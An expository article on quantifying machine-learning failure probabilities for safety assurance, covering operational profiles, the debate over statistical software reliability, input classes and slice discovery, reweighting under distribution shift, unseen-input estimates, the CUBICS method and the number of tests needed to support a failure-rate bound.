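# Statistical description of machine-learning behaviour over classes of inputs for safety assurance

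## How can a deterministic program have a probability of failure?

Safety engineers who cannot predict every output of a trained machine-learning model describe its behaviour statistically, by stating how often it fails over a defined set of inputs and how confident they are in that figure. For example, they might claim with 95% confidence that a network misreads fewer than one in a thousand stop signs in fog within 80 metres. Such claims matter most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in road vehicles, aviation, medical diagnosis and robotics.

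A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the program's outputs fit a body of example data. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights. From then on the model is a fixed function, which produces the same label whenever it is run on the same image under the same conditions. That label is either right or wrong, and repeating the run will not change it, so there seems to be no room for chance.

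Engineers would not need probabilities if they could check every input, and for small programs they sometimes can. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) estimates that within 24 hours a modest 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags. But there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of only 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, which is far too many to test.

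So engineers sample, but first they must define what they are counting. A *failure* is an output that violates a stated safety requirement for its input. A *trial* is the unit they score as a success or failure, such as a camera frame, an encounter with a pedestrian, a patient, or a conversation. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, divides a trial into a starting state, an input that sets the program running, and an outcome. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether the outcome was correct; for image recognition it is usually a set of labels that people assigned by hand. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use, and the *operational design domain* is the range of conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways in daylight. The resulting figures go into an *assurance case*, a structured argument,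 with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

### Unknown inputs and unknown faults

Reliability engineers traditionally call a failure "random" when a part wears out or breaks, and "systematic" when it comes from a design mistake, as software failures do. Bev Littlewood, who founded the Centre for Software Reliability at City University in London, has argued for decades that probability applies to systematic failures too, although the labels suggest that it applies only to hardware.

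Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts that software fails deterministically. If a program contains a fault, some set of inputs triggers it, and the program fails on every input from that set until somebody repairs the fault. But the people who rely on the program want to know when it will fail in service, which depends on when it next receives an input from that set, and nobody knows when that will be. The sequence of failures in service is therefore uncertain even though the program's response to each input is not. Littlewood concludes that engineers need probability for software just as they do for worn bearings.

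Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), add that the faults are also unknown. Engineers cannot say which untested inputs would cause a failure, because if they could, they would fix the program. Littlewood and Strigini also use "input" broadly, to include the program's stored state and the timing of events as well as the data that arrives.

The argument leads directly to a definition. Let F(x) = 1 if the output for input x is a failure and F(x) = 0 if it is not. Let Q(x) be the probability that the operational profile gives to x. Then the failure probability is

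p = Σ F(x) · Q(x),

summed over all inputs x. Where inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. All the chance in this formula sits in Q. F describes the program, and it is a fixed table of zeros and ones. Ashmore uses the picture of an urn in which each ball is an input and the mix of balls matches the mix of inputs in use. Someone has already painted the failing balls red, so to speak, and the only random act is the draw.

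Suppose a network that labels road signs will only ever receive 10,000 different images, all equally likely, and it mislabels 40 of them. Because the network is deterministic, it mislabels the same 40 every time it runs on the full set. In use, however, the images arrive at random. If each image is drawn independently, it has a 40 in 10,000 chance of being one that the network mislabels, so the failure probability is 0.4% per image. This means an average of one error in 250 images, but there is still about a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 250 (0.996^250 ≈ 0.37).

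The 0.4% depends on both the network and the road. If each of the 40 images that cause failures became ten times as common as any other image, the failure probability would rise to 400/10,360, or about 3.9%, even with the network's weights unchanged. Littlewood observes that conventional software behaves similarly, since the reliability of one operating system can differ greatly from site to site. Ladkin gives the example of a coin maker who certifies coins after tossing them indoors in summer, for a customer who means to toss them in a windy beer garden in winter. A failure probability is incomplete without an operational profile, which is one reason engineers divide inputs into classes and give a rate for each.

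### Chance and ignorance

Someone who knew the failure probability was exactly 0.4% still could not predict whether the program would fail on the next image. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call this aleatory uncertainty, or "uncertainty in the world". The next toss of a coin that everybody agrees is fair is uncertain in the same way. They interpret the failure probability as the proportion of failures in an imaginary, endless sequence of independently drawn inputs.

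Nobody knows the failure probability exactly. Engineers who draw 500 images and see two errors will estimate 0.4%, but a network with a true probability of 0.2% or 0.8% could easily have produced the same result. Littlewood and Rushby call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty *about* the world. More testing reduces it, just as more tosses reveal a coin's bias, but doesn't reduce aleatory uncertainty.

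A claim such as "fewer than one failure in a thousand inputs, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The one in a thousand is an upper bound on the probability that a randomly drawn input causes a failure. The 95% describes the test procedure, which would give a bound below the true failure probability in at most 5% of repetitions. Readers can easily mistake the 95% for the system's success rate, which is above 99.9% if the claim is true.

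### The case for treating design faults without numbers

Many practising engineers distrust failure probabilities for software, and in civil aviation that distrust is official. The American standards body RTCA publishes DO-178C, the guidance used to certify airliner software. It does not let developers derive a failure rate from the level of rigour to which they built a program, and it judged that the available methods for predicting reliability from development data did not deserve confidence. Regulators instead accept evidence that developers have met a list of objectives for writing and verifying the software. By contrast, the International Electrotechnical Commission recommends probabilistic testing in IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronics.

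Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend the aviation view. They point out that software, unlike metal, does not corrode or fatigue, and they would put the reliability of a software component at either one or zero. They mainly criticise the use of the Bernoulli process, the standard model of repeated trials, in which every trial has the same probability of failure and no trial affects another. In one of their counterexamples, a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter at each run may work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the following day.

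Ladkin replies to the counter example that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If engineers reset the memory to the same starting state before each run, earlier runs cannot influence later ones. Otherwise, the runs are not Bernoulli trials, and nobody should model them that way. On the leap-year example, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that the date is an input, and that a test which leaves out some of the dates on which the program will run is "a textbook mistake". In the formula, F equals 1 on one date in 1,461, and the test gave that date no weight. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the Bernoulli model does not suit every program, but they think it suits the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, because a year may pass between demands, so one outcome is unlikely to affect another.

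These replies seem to answer the counterexamples, but they answer less well a related worry of Daniels and Tudor's, that nobody can be sure of having identified everything a program depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood, who are on the statistical side of the debate, illustrate the problem in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). They describe a moderately critical application whose developer assured the assessors that it did not use satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. An operational profile based on the developer's account would have omitted those signals.

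The aviation camp also cites its safety record. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini find the record impressive, but they note that an appeal to 30 years of experience is also a statistical argument, though a loosely stated one. Knowing that a fleet has flown safely is also different from being confident in a new aircraft before it enters service. Littlewood had earlier objected that even good data on a development process would show only the average reliability it yields, and individual products vary around that average. Both sides agree that testing before service cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as the one in a billion per flight hour required for aviation's most critical functions.

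Statistical testing can show that a system meets more modest targets. When regulators assessed the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the evidence included its development process, an analysis of its code, and intensive tests that did not mirror real demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that this evidence supported a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand, but not the 10^-4 originally required. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the 10^-3 figure with high confidence.

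Declining to give a number for software failure can misdirect safety work, as Ashmore shows with a small fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. A system fails if mechanical part C fails, at a rate of 10^-5, or if software component A and its mechanical backup B fail together, with B failing at a rate of 10^-2. Analysts who enter an implausibly low rate for A, such as 10^-31, will conclude that C is the weak point and try to improve it. But if the lowest rate they can justify for A is 10^-2, then A and B fail together at a rate of about 10^-4, assuming independent failures. That is ten times the rate for C, so the analysts should work on A and B first.

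Daniels and Tudor place most of their hope in better requirements and in formal proof that a program meets them. In the accidents they review, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway partly because the software was required to hold back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. Whatever its merits for conventional software, this approach depends on somebody being able to write the requirements down.

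### What changes when the program is learned

Nobody can write a complete specification for a pedestrian detector. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, point out that the concept "pedestrian" does not exist at the level of pixel values. They call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". Developers fill this gap with examples, so the data set becomes an implicit specification, and any kind of pedestrian missing from the data is also missing from the specification.

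Learned models also fail differently from conventional software. A leap-year bug affects one date and comes from one faulty line of code. Learned models often lack robustness, meaning that two nearly identical inputs can produce different outputs, so the inputs on which F equals 1 are likely to lie in many small regions scattered across the input space. A correct answer on one image is therefore weak evidence about similar images. This is partly a difference of degree, since Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2000 that a digital system's success in one context rarely lets engineers predict its behaviour in a similar one. But a network's failures may not come from any faulty line. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards, in which some condition in the surroundings exposes a limitation of the system even though no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake.

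Statistical evaluation also depends on the oracle, the means of judging whether each output is correct. Ladkin and Littlewood list perfect failure detection among its conditions, meaning that testers must catch every failure and raise no false alarms. Human labels do not meet that standard. In the example of 10,000 road signs, labellers who got 1% of the images wrong would make about 100 correct outputs look like failures, compared with 40 real failures. Some cases have no agreed answer. In a worked example, Burton and Herd treat an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian as a source of severe uncertainty. One of their remedies is to change the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not.

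Finally, learned models normally fail on some inputs. Littlewood and Strigini could assume that engineers would fix any fault they knew of, but developers of a learned model may know that it does poorly on certain inputs and be unable to correct these without making others worse. Burton and Herd assume that errors will remain in any realistic application. They define safety using a contract, which requires the output to satisfy stated guarantees for every input that meets stated assumptions about the operational design domain. The model is acceptably safe if the probability of breaking the contract, weighted by how often each input occurs, is small enough to meet a criterion fixed in advance. This probability is the failure probability p, restricted to the design domain.

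The definition is exact, but applying it requires knowing Q, and Burton and Herd hold that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution for something as complex as automated driving. A common estimate counts failures in a test set and gives every sample equal weight. This equals p only if the samples occur in the same proportions as inputs on the road. In the example above, the equally weighted estimate would still be 0.4% after the mix of inputs on the road had changed and the true figure had risen to 3.9%.

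Burton and Herd use a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to classify the uncertainty that remains after a rate has been measured. The first two levels are variation in the world itself and statistical uncertainty of the sort that a confidence interval expresses. These correspond roughly to Littlewood and Rushby's two kinds. The next level is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for instance whether the test images resemble the real ones. The last is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure of the situation well enough to assign probabilities at all. A narrow confidence interval addresses only the statistical uncertainty. An engineer can measure a network's robustness to noise very precisely and still have no grounds for thinking that the measurement is relevant to accidents. Burton and Herd conclude that an assurance case for a learned system will always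 need qualitative argument alongside its numbers, and the estimate of Q, at least, seems to need it.

### When the same input gives different outputs

So far we have treated the model as a fixed function, which is only approximately true in practice. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so each addition may involve rounding, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1.

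The effect is easiest to see in language models, networks that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Operators often make them pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The output can vary even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest score. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different completions, and the most frequent appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

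He and colleagues found that the variation arises because a server groups requests from several users into a batch and runs them together. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, and hence the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This differs from a common explanation, which is that the variation comes from parallel processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

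Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In a separate timing test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 in the faster of their two repeatable versions, a slowdown of about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later implementation. Fixing the batch size is not always enough to make output repeatable. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. The problem is worst in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to different reasoning and sometimes a different answer.

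Littlewood's argument does not require perfect repeatability. In 2000 he remarked that software failures are often hard to reproduce because they depend on factors such as the activity of other programs on the same machine, and he took this as a further reason to use probability. To account for this variation in the formula, engineers can count the batch size, the hardware and any random seed as part of the input, as Littlewood and Strigini's broad definition allows. F is then still a table of zeros and ones. Alternatively, they can keep the input as the user sees it and let F(x) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the output for x is a failure.

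Answers can vary without any of them being a failure. Both answers about Feynman are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. If a requirement ruled out the less specific answer, F would be about 0.008 for that prompt, and a tester who ran it once would have a 99.2% chance of seeing an acceptable answer and missing the problem.

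## How are inputs divided into classes, and what if their frequencies change?

An overall failure rate is an average, so it can hide a kind of input on which the system often fails. Suppose a network that recognises stop signs misses 0.1% of them in clear weather and 10% in fog. If 3% of its inputs come from foggy weather, it misses about 0.4% overall, and that figure doesn't show the much higher rate in fog. Engineers therefore divide inputs into classes and estimate a failure rate for each. An *input class* is any defined set of inputs, such as "stop signs in fog within 80 metres". Engineers can also use the class rates to recalculate the overall rate when the mix of inputs changes.

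### Where the classes come from

Dividing inputs into classes usually starts from the operational design domain. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) gives the example of a network that detects traffic signs. Hawkins lists six conditions that could affect the network: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each condition has three or four levels, and each combination of levels can serve as a class.

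Engineers can also define classes by the harm that a wrong output would do. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. A hazard analysis might therefore put 40 mph signs in their own class and count only the dangerous misreadings as failures. The guidance also recommends considering the known weaknesses of the technology. In its traffic-sign example, fog is hard for the camera, so the verification images include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, which experts chose because they trouble human drivers or earlier automated systems.

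Other classes are groups of people. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was meant for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that leading skin-lesion classifiers do noticeably worse on darker skin, which was underrepresented in their training data. A patient with dark skin faces the higher error rate at every appointment, even if the average over all patients is good.

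### Searching for groups with high error

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the relevant factor. Since about 2019, researchers have developed algorithms that search test results for groups of inputs with unusually high error. They call such groups "slices" and the search "slice discovery". *GH-ESD* (2025) sets out the usual definition, under which a group is a slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen threshold. An algorithm could meet this definition by putting every failure into one group, so the members must also have something in common that a person can describe.

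Many algorithms look for clusters of similar inputs by comparing the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent them. Konforti and colleagues apply this to networks that first predict named concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a skin lesion, and then derive a diagnosis from those concepts. Their clusters therefore come with a list of the concepts most closely tied to the network's errors. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for kinds of text that a toxicity classifier gets wrong, and has a person check whether selected examples belong to the group.

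In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start instead from a list of properties that safety experts care about. They use CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to tag each pedestrian with properties such as age and clothing colour. An algorithm then searches single tags and pairs of tags for groups that are both large and error-prone. For one pedestrian detector, they estimate that the worst of the five top-ranked groups contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall. Partial concealment, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups.

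A search of this kind can only find weaknesses along dimensions that someone has listed. Clustering can find others, but the results may be hard to use. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three clustering methods on a network that should have recognised people in celebrity photographs, one method put 64% of the missed people into its top group, which is too broad for a developer to see what to fix. In pilot studies for *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people who saw the same group of images disagreed about what the model was getting wrong.

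An algorithm that searches for groups with high error rates can also report a weakness that is due to chance. Suppose a network fails on 5% of inputs everywhere, and the algorithm examines 1,000 separate groups of 100 inputs. The group with the most failures will typically contain about 13, and the algorithm will report it as a weakness. An error rate calculated from the data used to select the group is therefore likely to be too high, and engineers need fresh inputs from the same group to estimate it fairly.

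### Fog in the world and fog in the data

Safety requirements describe the world, but a network receives only data. Hawkins distinguishes the "semantic" input space, which includes roads and weather, from the "syntactic" one, which includes image size and resolution. A class that engineers define in one space may not match the class they test in the other.

In Hawkins's example, engineers test how the network handles fog by adding artificial haze to images, and the chosen model keeps its required accuracy up to a haze setting of 0.5. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and it can come with a wet lens or glare from headlights. An even haze over the whole image would reproduce none of these effects. The test supports a claim about images with haze up to 0.5, but someone still has to argue that those images adequately represent fog.

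Automatic tags can go wrong in a similar way. If only half the images tagged "fog" show fog and the rest show clear weather, the failure rate for the tag will be about 5%, midway between the 10% rate in fog and the 0.1% rate in clear weather. The network will then appear to fail half as often in fog as it does. Gannamaneni and colleagues measured an error of this kind in the celebrity photographs, for which human annotations were available. CLIP tagged 7,393 images as women wearing hats, but only 2,947 images had that annotation. The network's error rate was 38% on the tagged images and 69% on the annotated ones.

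If engineers know how often the tags are right, they can estimate the true rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated tag accuracy for their driving data by checking 60 images per attribute by hand. On the celebrity photographs, their correction raised the estimated rate for women in hats from 38% to 61%. The correction relies on the network failing equally often on correctly and incorrectly tagged members of a group, which they found is not always the case. Murkiness that prevents CLIP from tagging an image correctly may well also cause the network under test to fail.

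### How class rates combine

Let q_k be the share of operational inputs that fall in class k, which is the sum of Q(x) over the inputs in that class. Let p_k be the failure probability within the class. Then the overall failure probability is

p = Σ q_k · p_k,

summed over all classes. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build their method for assessing classifiers on this formula. It requires each input to belong to exactly one class. Groups from a search algorithm often break this rule. The top seven groups in the celebrity test all involved hats, and a single photograph could belong to every one of them.

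With 3% fog, the stop-sign network has an overall rate of 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 10%, or about 0.4%. If the car moves to a region where 30% of inputs are foggy, the rate rises almost eightfold to 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 10%, or about 3.1%, with no change to the model. A limit of 0.5% on the overall rate would hold only while less than about 4% of inputs were foggy.

### Reweighting old test results

Engineers who know the new frequencies can put them into the formula and keep the old class rates, without running new tests. Pollsters similarly reweight responses when their sample contains too few young people. In the example, each old result from fog would count ten times as much as before (30% divided by 3%), and each result from clear weather about 0.72 times as much.

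*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of this for machine learning. Users write short rules that sort inputs into groups, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method compares how often the rules apply in the old test data and in a sample of new data, and adjusts the old results to match. The new data don't need to be labelled with correct answers, because the method needs only their group frequencies. In the paper's experiments, its estimates of performance on the new data were up to three times as accurate as those of standard reweighting methods.

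Reweighting gives the right answer only if the failure rate within each class stays the same. Suppose the "fog" class includes both thin fog, in which the network misses 4% of signs, and dense fog, in which it misses 40%. The 10% figure came from a place where five-sixths of the fog was thin.

| | Clear | Thin fog | Dense fog | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in each class | 0.1% | 4% | 40% | |
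| Share of inputs at first | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| More fog, mostly thin as before | 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.1% |
| More fog, half of it dense | 70% | 15% | 15% | 6.7% |

An engineer who recorded only "fog" and "clear" would estimate 3.1% in both foggier places, less than half the true rate in the second. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimate is biased if a relevant property changes and the user's groups do not capture it. Reweighting also magnifies chance variation. A test of 1,000 inputs with 3% fog includes only 30 foggy ones, so after reweighting to 30% fog, each extra failure among them raises the overall estimate by one percentage point. If the old test included no fog, reweighting cannot replace the missing results.

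The rate within a class can also change because the correct answers change. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split a fall in performance into a part due to changes in input frequencies and a part due to changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Their example is an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Two patients with identical records may have different outcomes in different hospitals, for instance because doctors record diseases differently, so the same prediction can be right in one hospital and wrong in the other. Reweighting cannot correct for this. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds that the relationship can be compared only on inputs that occur in both settings.

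Singh and colleagues also warn that a small change in the average can hide a large change in a subgroup. If accuracy is 85% in one hospital and 83% in another, the difference may look harmless even though accuracy for some group of patients is much lower in the second hospital.

### How far can the overall rate move?

Even without knowing the new frequencies exactly, engineers can limit how far the overall rate could move. Let q_k and q′_k be the old and new shares of class k. The *total variation distance* between them is

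D = ½ Σ |q′_k − q_k|.

This is the total share of inputs that has moved from shrinking classes to growing ones. At worst, all of it moves from the class with the lowest failure rate to the class with the highest. So if the class rates stay fixed, the overall rate can change by at most

D × (highest class rate − lowest class rate).

When fog rises from 3% to 30%, D is 0.27. With only two classes, "clear" and "fog", the limit is 0.27 × 9.9, or about 2.7 percentage points, which matches the rise from 0.4% to 3.1%. With thin and dense fog as separate classes, D is still 0.27 for the bottom row of the table, but the limit is 10.8 points because the class rates now range from 0.1% to 40%. The actual rise in that row is 6.3 points, which exceeds the two-class limit because the rate within "fog" changed. An engineer who knew none of the class rates could say only that the overall rate might rise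 by up to 27 points.

### Estimating how often each class occurs

Engineers find the shares q_k by recording inputs during real or trial operation and counting how many fall in each class. If the classes are very small regions of the input space, most will contain no recorded inputs, and simple counting fails. Dong and colleagues instead use *kernel density estimation*, which spreads each recorded input's weight over nearby regions. In a two-dimensional example with 62,500 small square regions, the average failure rate was 0.30% when every region counted equally and 0.49% when they weighted the regions by estimated frequency of use. Images have far too many dimensions for this method, so they first compress each image into a short list of features and estimate frequencies among those.

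The estimate depends on how well the recorded sample represents operating conditions, and training data usually represent them poorly. Developers often balance the data so that a network is trained on enough examples of everything it must recognise. In Hawkins's example, developers discard surplus images of speed-limit signs to meet a requirement for equal numbers of images of each type of sign. A test set with equal numbers of foggy and clear images would give a failure rate of about 5% for the stop-sign network, whereas the true rate with 3% fog is 0.4%.

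Hawkins therefore advises against balancing the verification data in the same way. But the verification set in the example has extra images of extreme conditions, so its raw average would not equal the operational rate either. Testers can collect any number of foggy images to measure the rate in fog, provided they weight each class by its frequency in real driving when they combine the rates.

### Inputs of a kind nobody has seen

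A record of past inputs says nothing directly about kinds of input that it lacks. It does allow an estimate of how common they are, by a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during the Second World War while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

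(number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations).

Suppose a delivery robot has met 20 obstacles: eight pedestrians, five cyclists, three dogs, two prams, a horse and a wheelchair user. It has met two types exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next obstacle will be of a new type is 2 in 20, or 10%. Simple counting would put that chance at zero because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, it divides all the probability among types already seen.

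The method works because it counts the observations whose type would have been new to the robot if it had seen only the other 19. The horse and the wheelchair user meet this condition, but the other 18 observations do not, because the list contains another example of each type. This estimates the chance of a new type after 19 observations, so the figure is on average slightly too high for 20. The argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from the operational profile, so it does not apply to a balanced data set.

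Good–Turing estimates the total share of inputs that belong to unseen types, but it doesn't identify those types or show whether the system would fail on them. A cautious engineer could count all of these inputs as failures and add 10% to the overall failure rate. The estimate also depends on how finely the observer divides inputs into types. If the robot's makers counted each breed of dog as a separate type, more types would appear only once and the estimate would rise.

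Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to types with too few examples. They used 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, so the average number of recordings per type fell from about 110 to 20. When they divided wearable-sensor data more finely still, types with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95% of the estimated operational profile. They calculated this share from observed frequencies, which give unseen types no weight, so the true share may be higher.

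### The price of fine classes

Coarse classes can hide regions where the network performs badly, as "fog" hid dense fog. But dividing inputs finely enough to expose every such region can require an impossible amount of testing. The six features in Hawkins's example have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one class is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure (the next section explains why). Doing this for every combination would take 516,672 tests, even if the network never failed. Adding one more feature with three levels would triple that total.

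Some combinations may be impossible in practice, and Hawkins asks for data only on the "viable" ones. Even so, the data set in the example has about 52,000 images covering 43 types of sign, or roughly 30 images per combination if they were evenly spread. They were not, and the developers had to add synthetic images because too few showed heavy rain. Testing so many classes also produces false passes. If the failure rate were just above 1% in all 1,728 classes, about 86 of them would still pass all 299 tests.

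Testing only the overall failure rate takes far fewer tests, but it can miss a high failure rate in one class. A sample of 299 inputs from the operational profile would include about nine from fog. The stop-sign network, which misses 10% of signs in fog, would have about a 30% chance of passing all 299 tests. The resulting claim that it fails on fewer than 1% of inputs overall would be true, but a driver could not rely on that rate in fog.

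Hawkins develops the description of the design domain step by step, adding detail where a feature turns out to affect the network's output. This concentrates testing on the divisions that affect the output, but it cannot protect against a feature whose effect nobody has noticed.

### CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method that keeps classes separate and shows how little is known about some of them. It divides the design domain into "situations", such as rain at night, and estimates a success rate for each. It weights these estimates by how often each situation occurs and combines them into one overall figure for the component. The evidence can come from a system running in "shadow mode", in which it processes real inputs but does not control the vehicle.

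For each situation, CUBICS records successes, failures and a measure of remaining uncertainty. If a component has succeeded r times and failed s times, the standard settings give an estimated success rate of (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As results accumulate, the estimate approaches the observed rate and the uncertainty approaches zero. When the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, a failure when rain is 80% likely adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy situation and 0.2 to the dry one.

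Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, though less certain for rare situations. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, counting each person in the images as a trial and each missed person as a failure. The detector found 65% of people both overall and in clear daytime conditions. On rainy nights it found 218 of 375 people, or 58%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. For that class, CUBICS estimates a detection rate of 25% with an uncertainty of 0.083, more than 150 times the uncertainty for clear days.

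Herd and colleagues conclude that fog at dawn or dusk needs more testing, or that the system should not be used in those conditions, because there are so few data. But the results are already evidence of a real weakness. If the 22 results are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of people detected is about 8% to 45%, well below the 65% detected overall. If several of those people appeared in the same image, the evidence is weaker.

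The weighted overall estimate was 65.3%, the same as the estimate from pooling all the results, as expected because the frequencies and detection rates came from the same images. Its uncertainty was about 21 times as large as the pooled estimate's because it included uncertainty about rare situations and about the frequencies themselves. The evaluation did not include a data set with a different mix of weather, where weighting by situation should help most.

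CUBICS also depends on sorting inputs correctly. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into other situations and found that moving even a small share visibly inflated the estimate for foggy dawns. They judge the method robust to moderate errors, but their counts suggest that estimates for rare situations are easily distorted. The data include only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Moving 1% of the clear-day results into that group would add 42 people, of whom 27 were detected. The estimated detection rate would double from 25% to 50%, and its stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the wrong estimate would appear more precise.

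Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic design domain with dozens of features would produce far too many situations, most with hardly any data, and suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy. They also note that CUBICS assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation, never discounts old results, and leaves out of its overall figure any situation that nobody has encountered or thought of.

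## How many tests support a stated failure rate?

The previous section's figure of 299 tests per class comes from the binomial model, which applies the Bernoulli process to a fixed number of trials. If p is the failure probability, one trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. A network that fails on 1% of inputs passes all 299 tests with probability 0.99^299, which is just under 5%, and a network with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass.

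For other targets, engineers need the smallest n for which (1 − p)^n is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Target failure rate | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

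When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, n tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

### When some tests fail

Even a good network may fail a test by bad luck, so engineers also need a bound that allows for failures. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard one in 1934. If k out of n tests fail, the upper confidence bound is the value of p at which there would be exactly a 5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures:

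Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. If k is zero, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, as before. For larger k, a computer finds p by trial and error.

For the earlier example of two errors in 500 images, the upper bound is about 1.25%. To support a bound of 1%, engineers need 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one failure or 628 with two.

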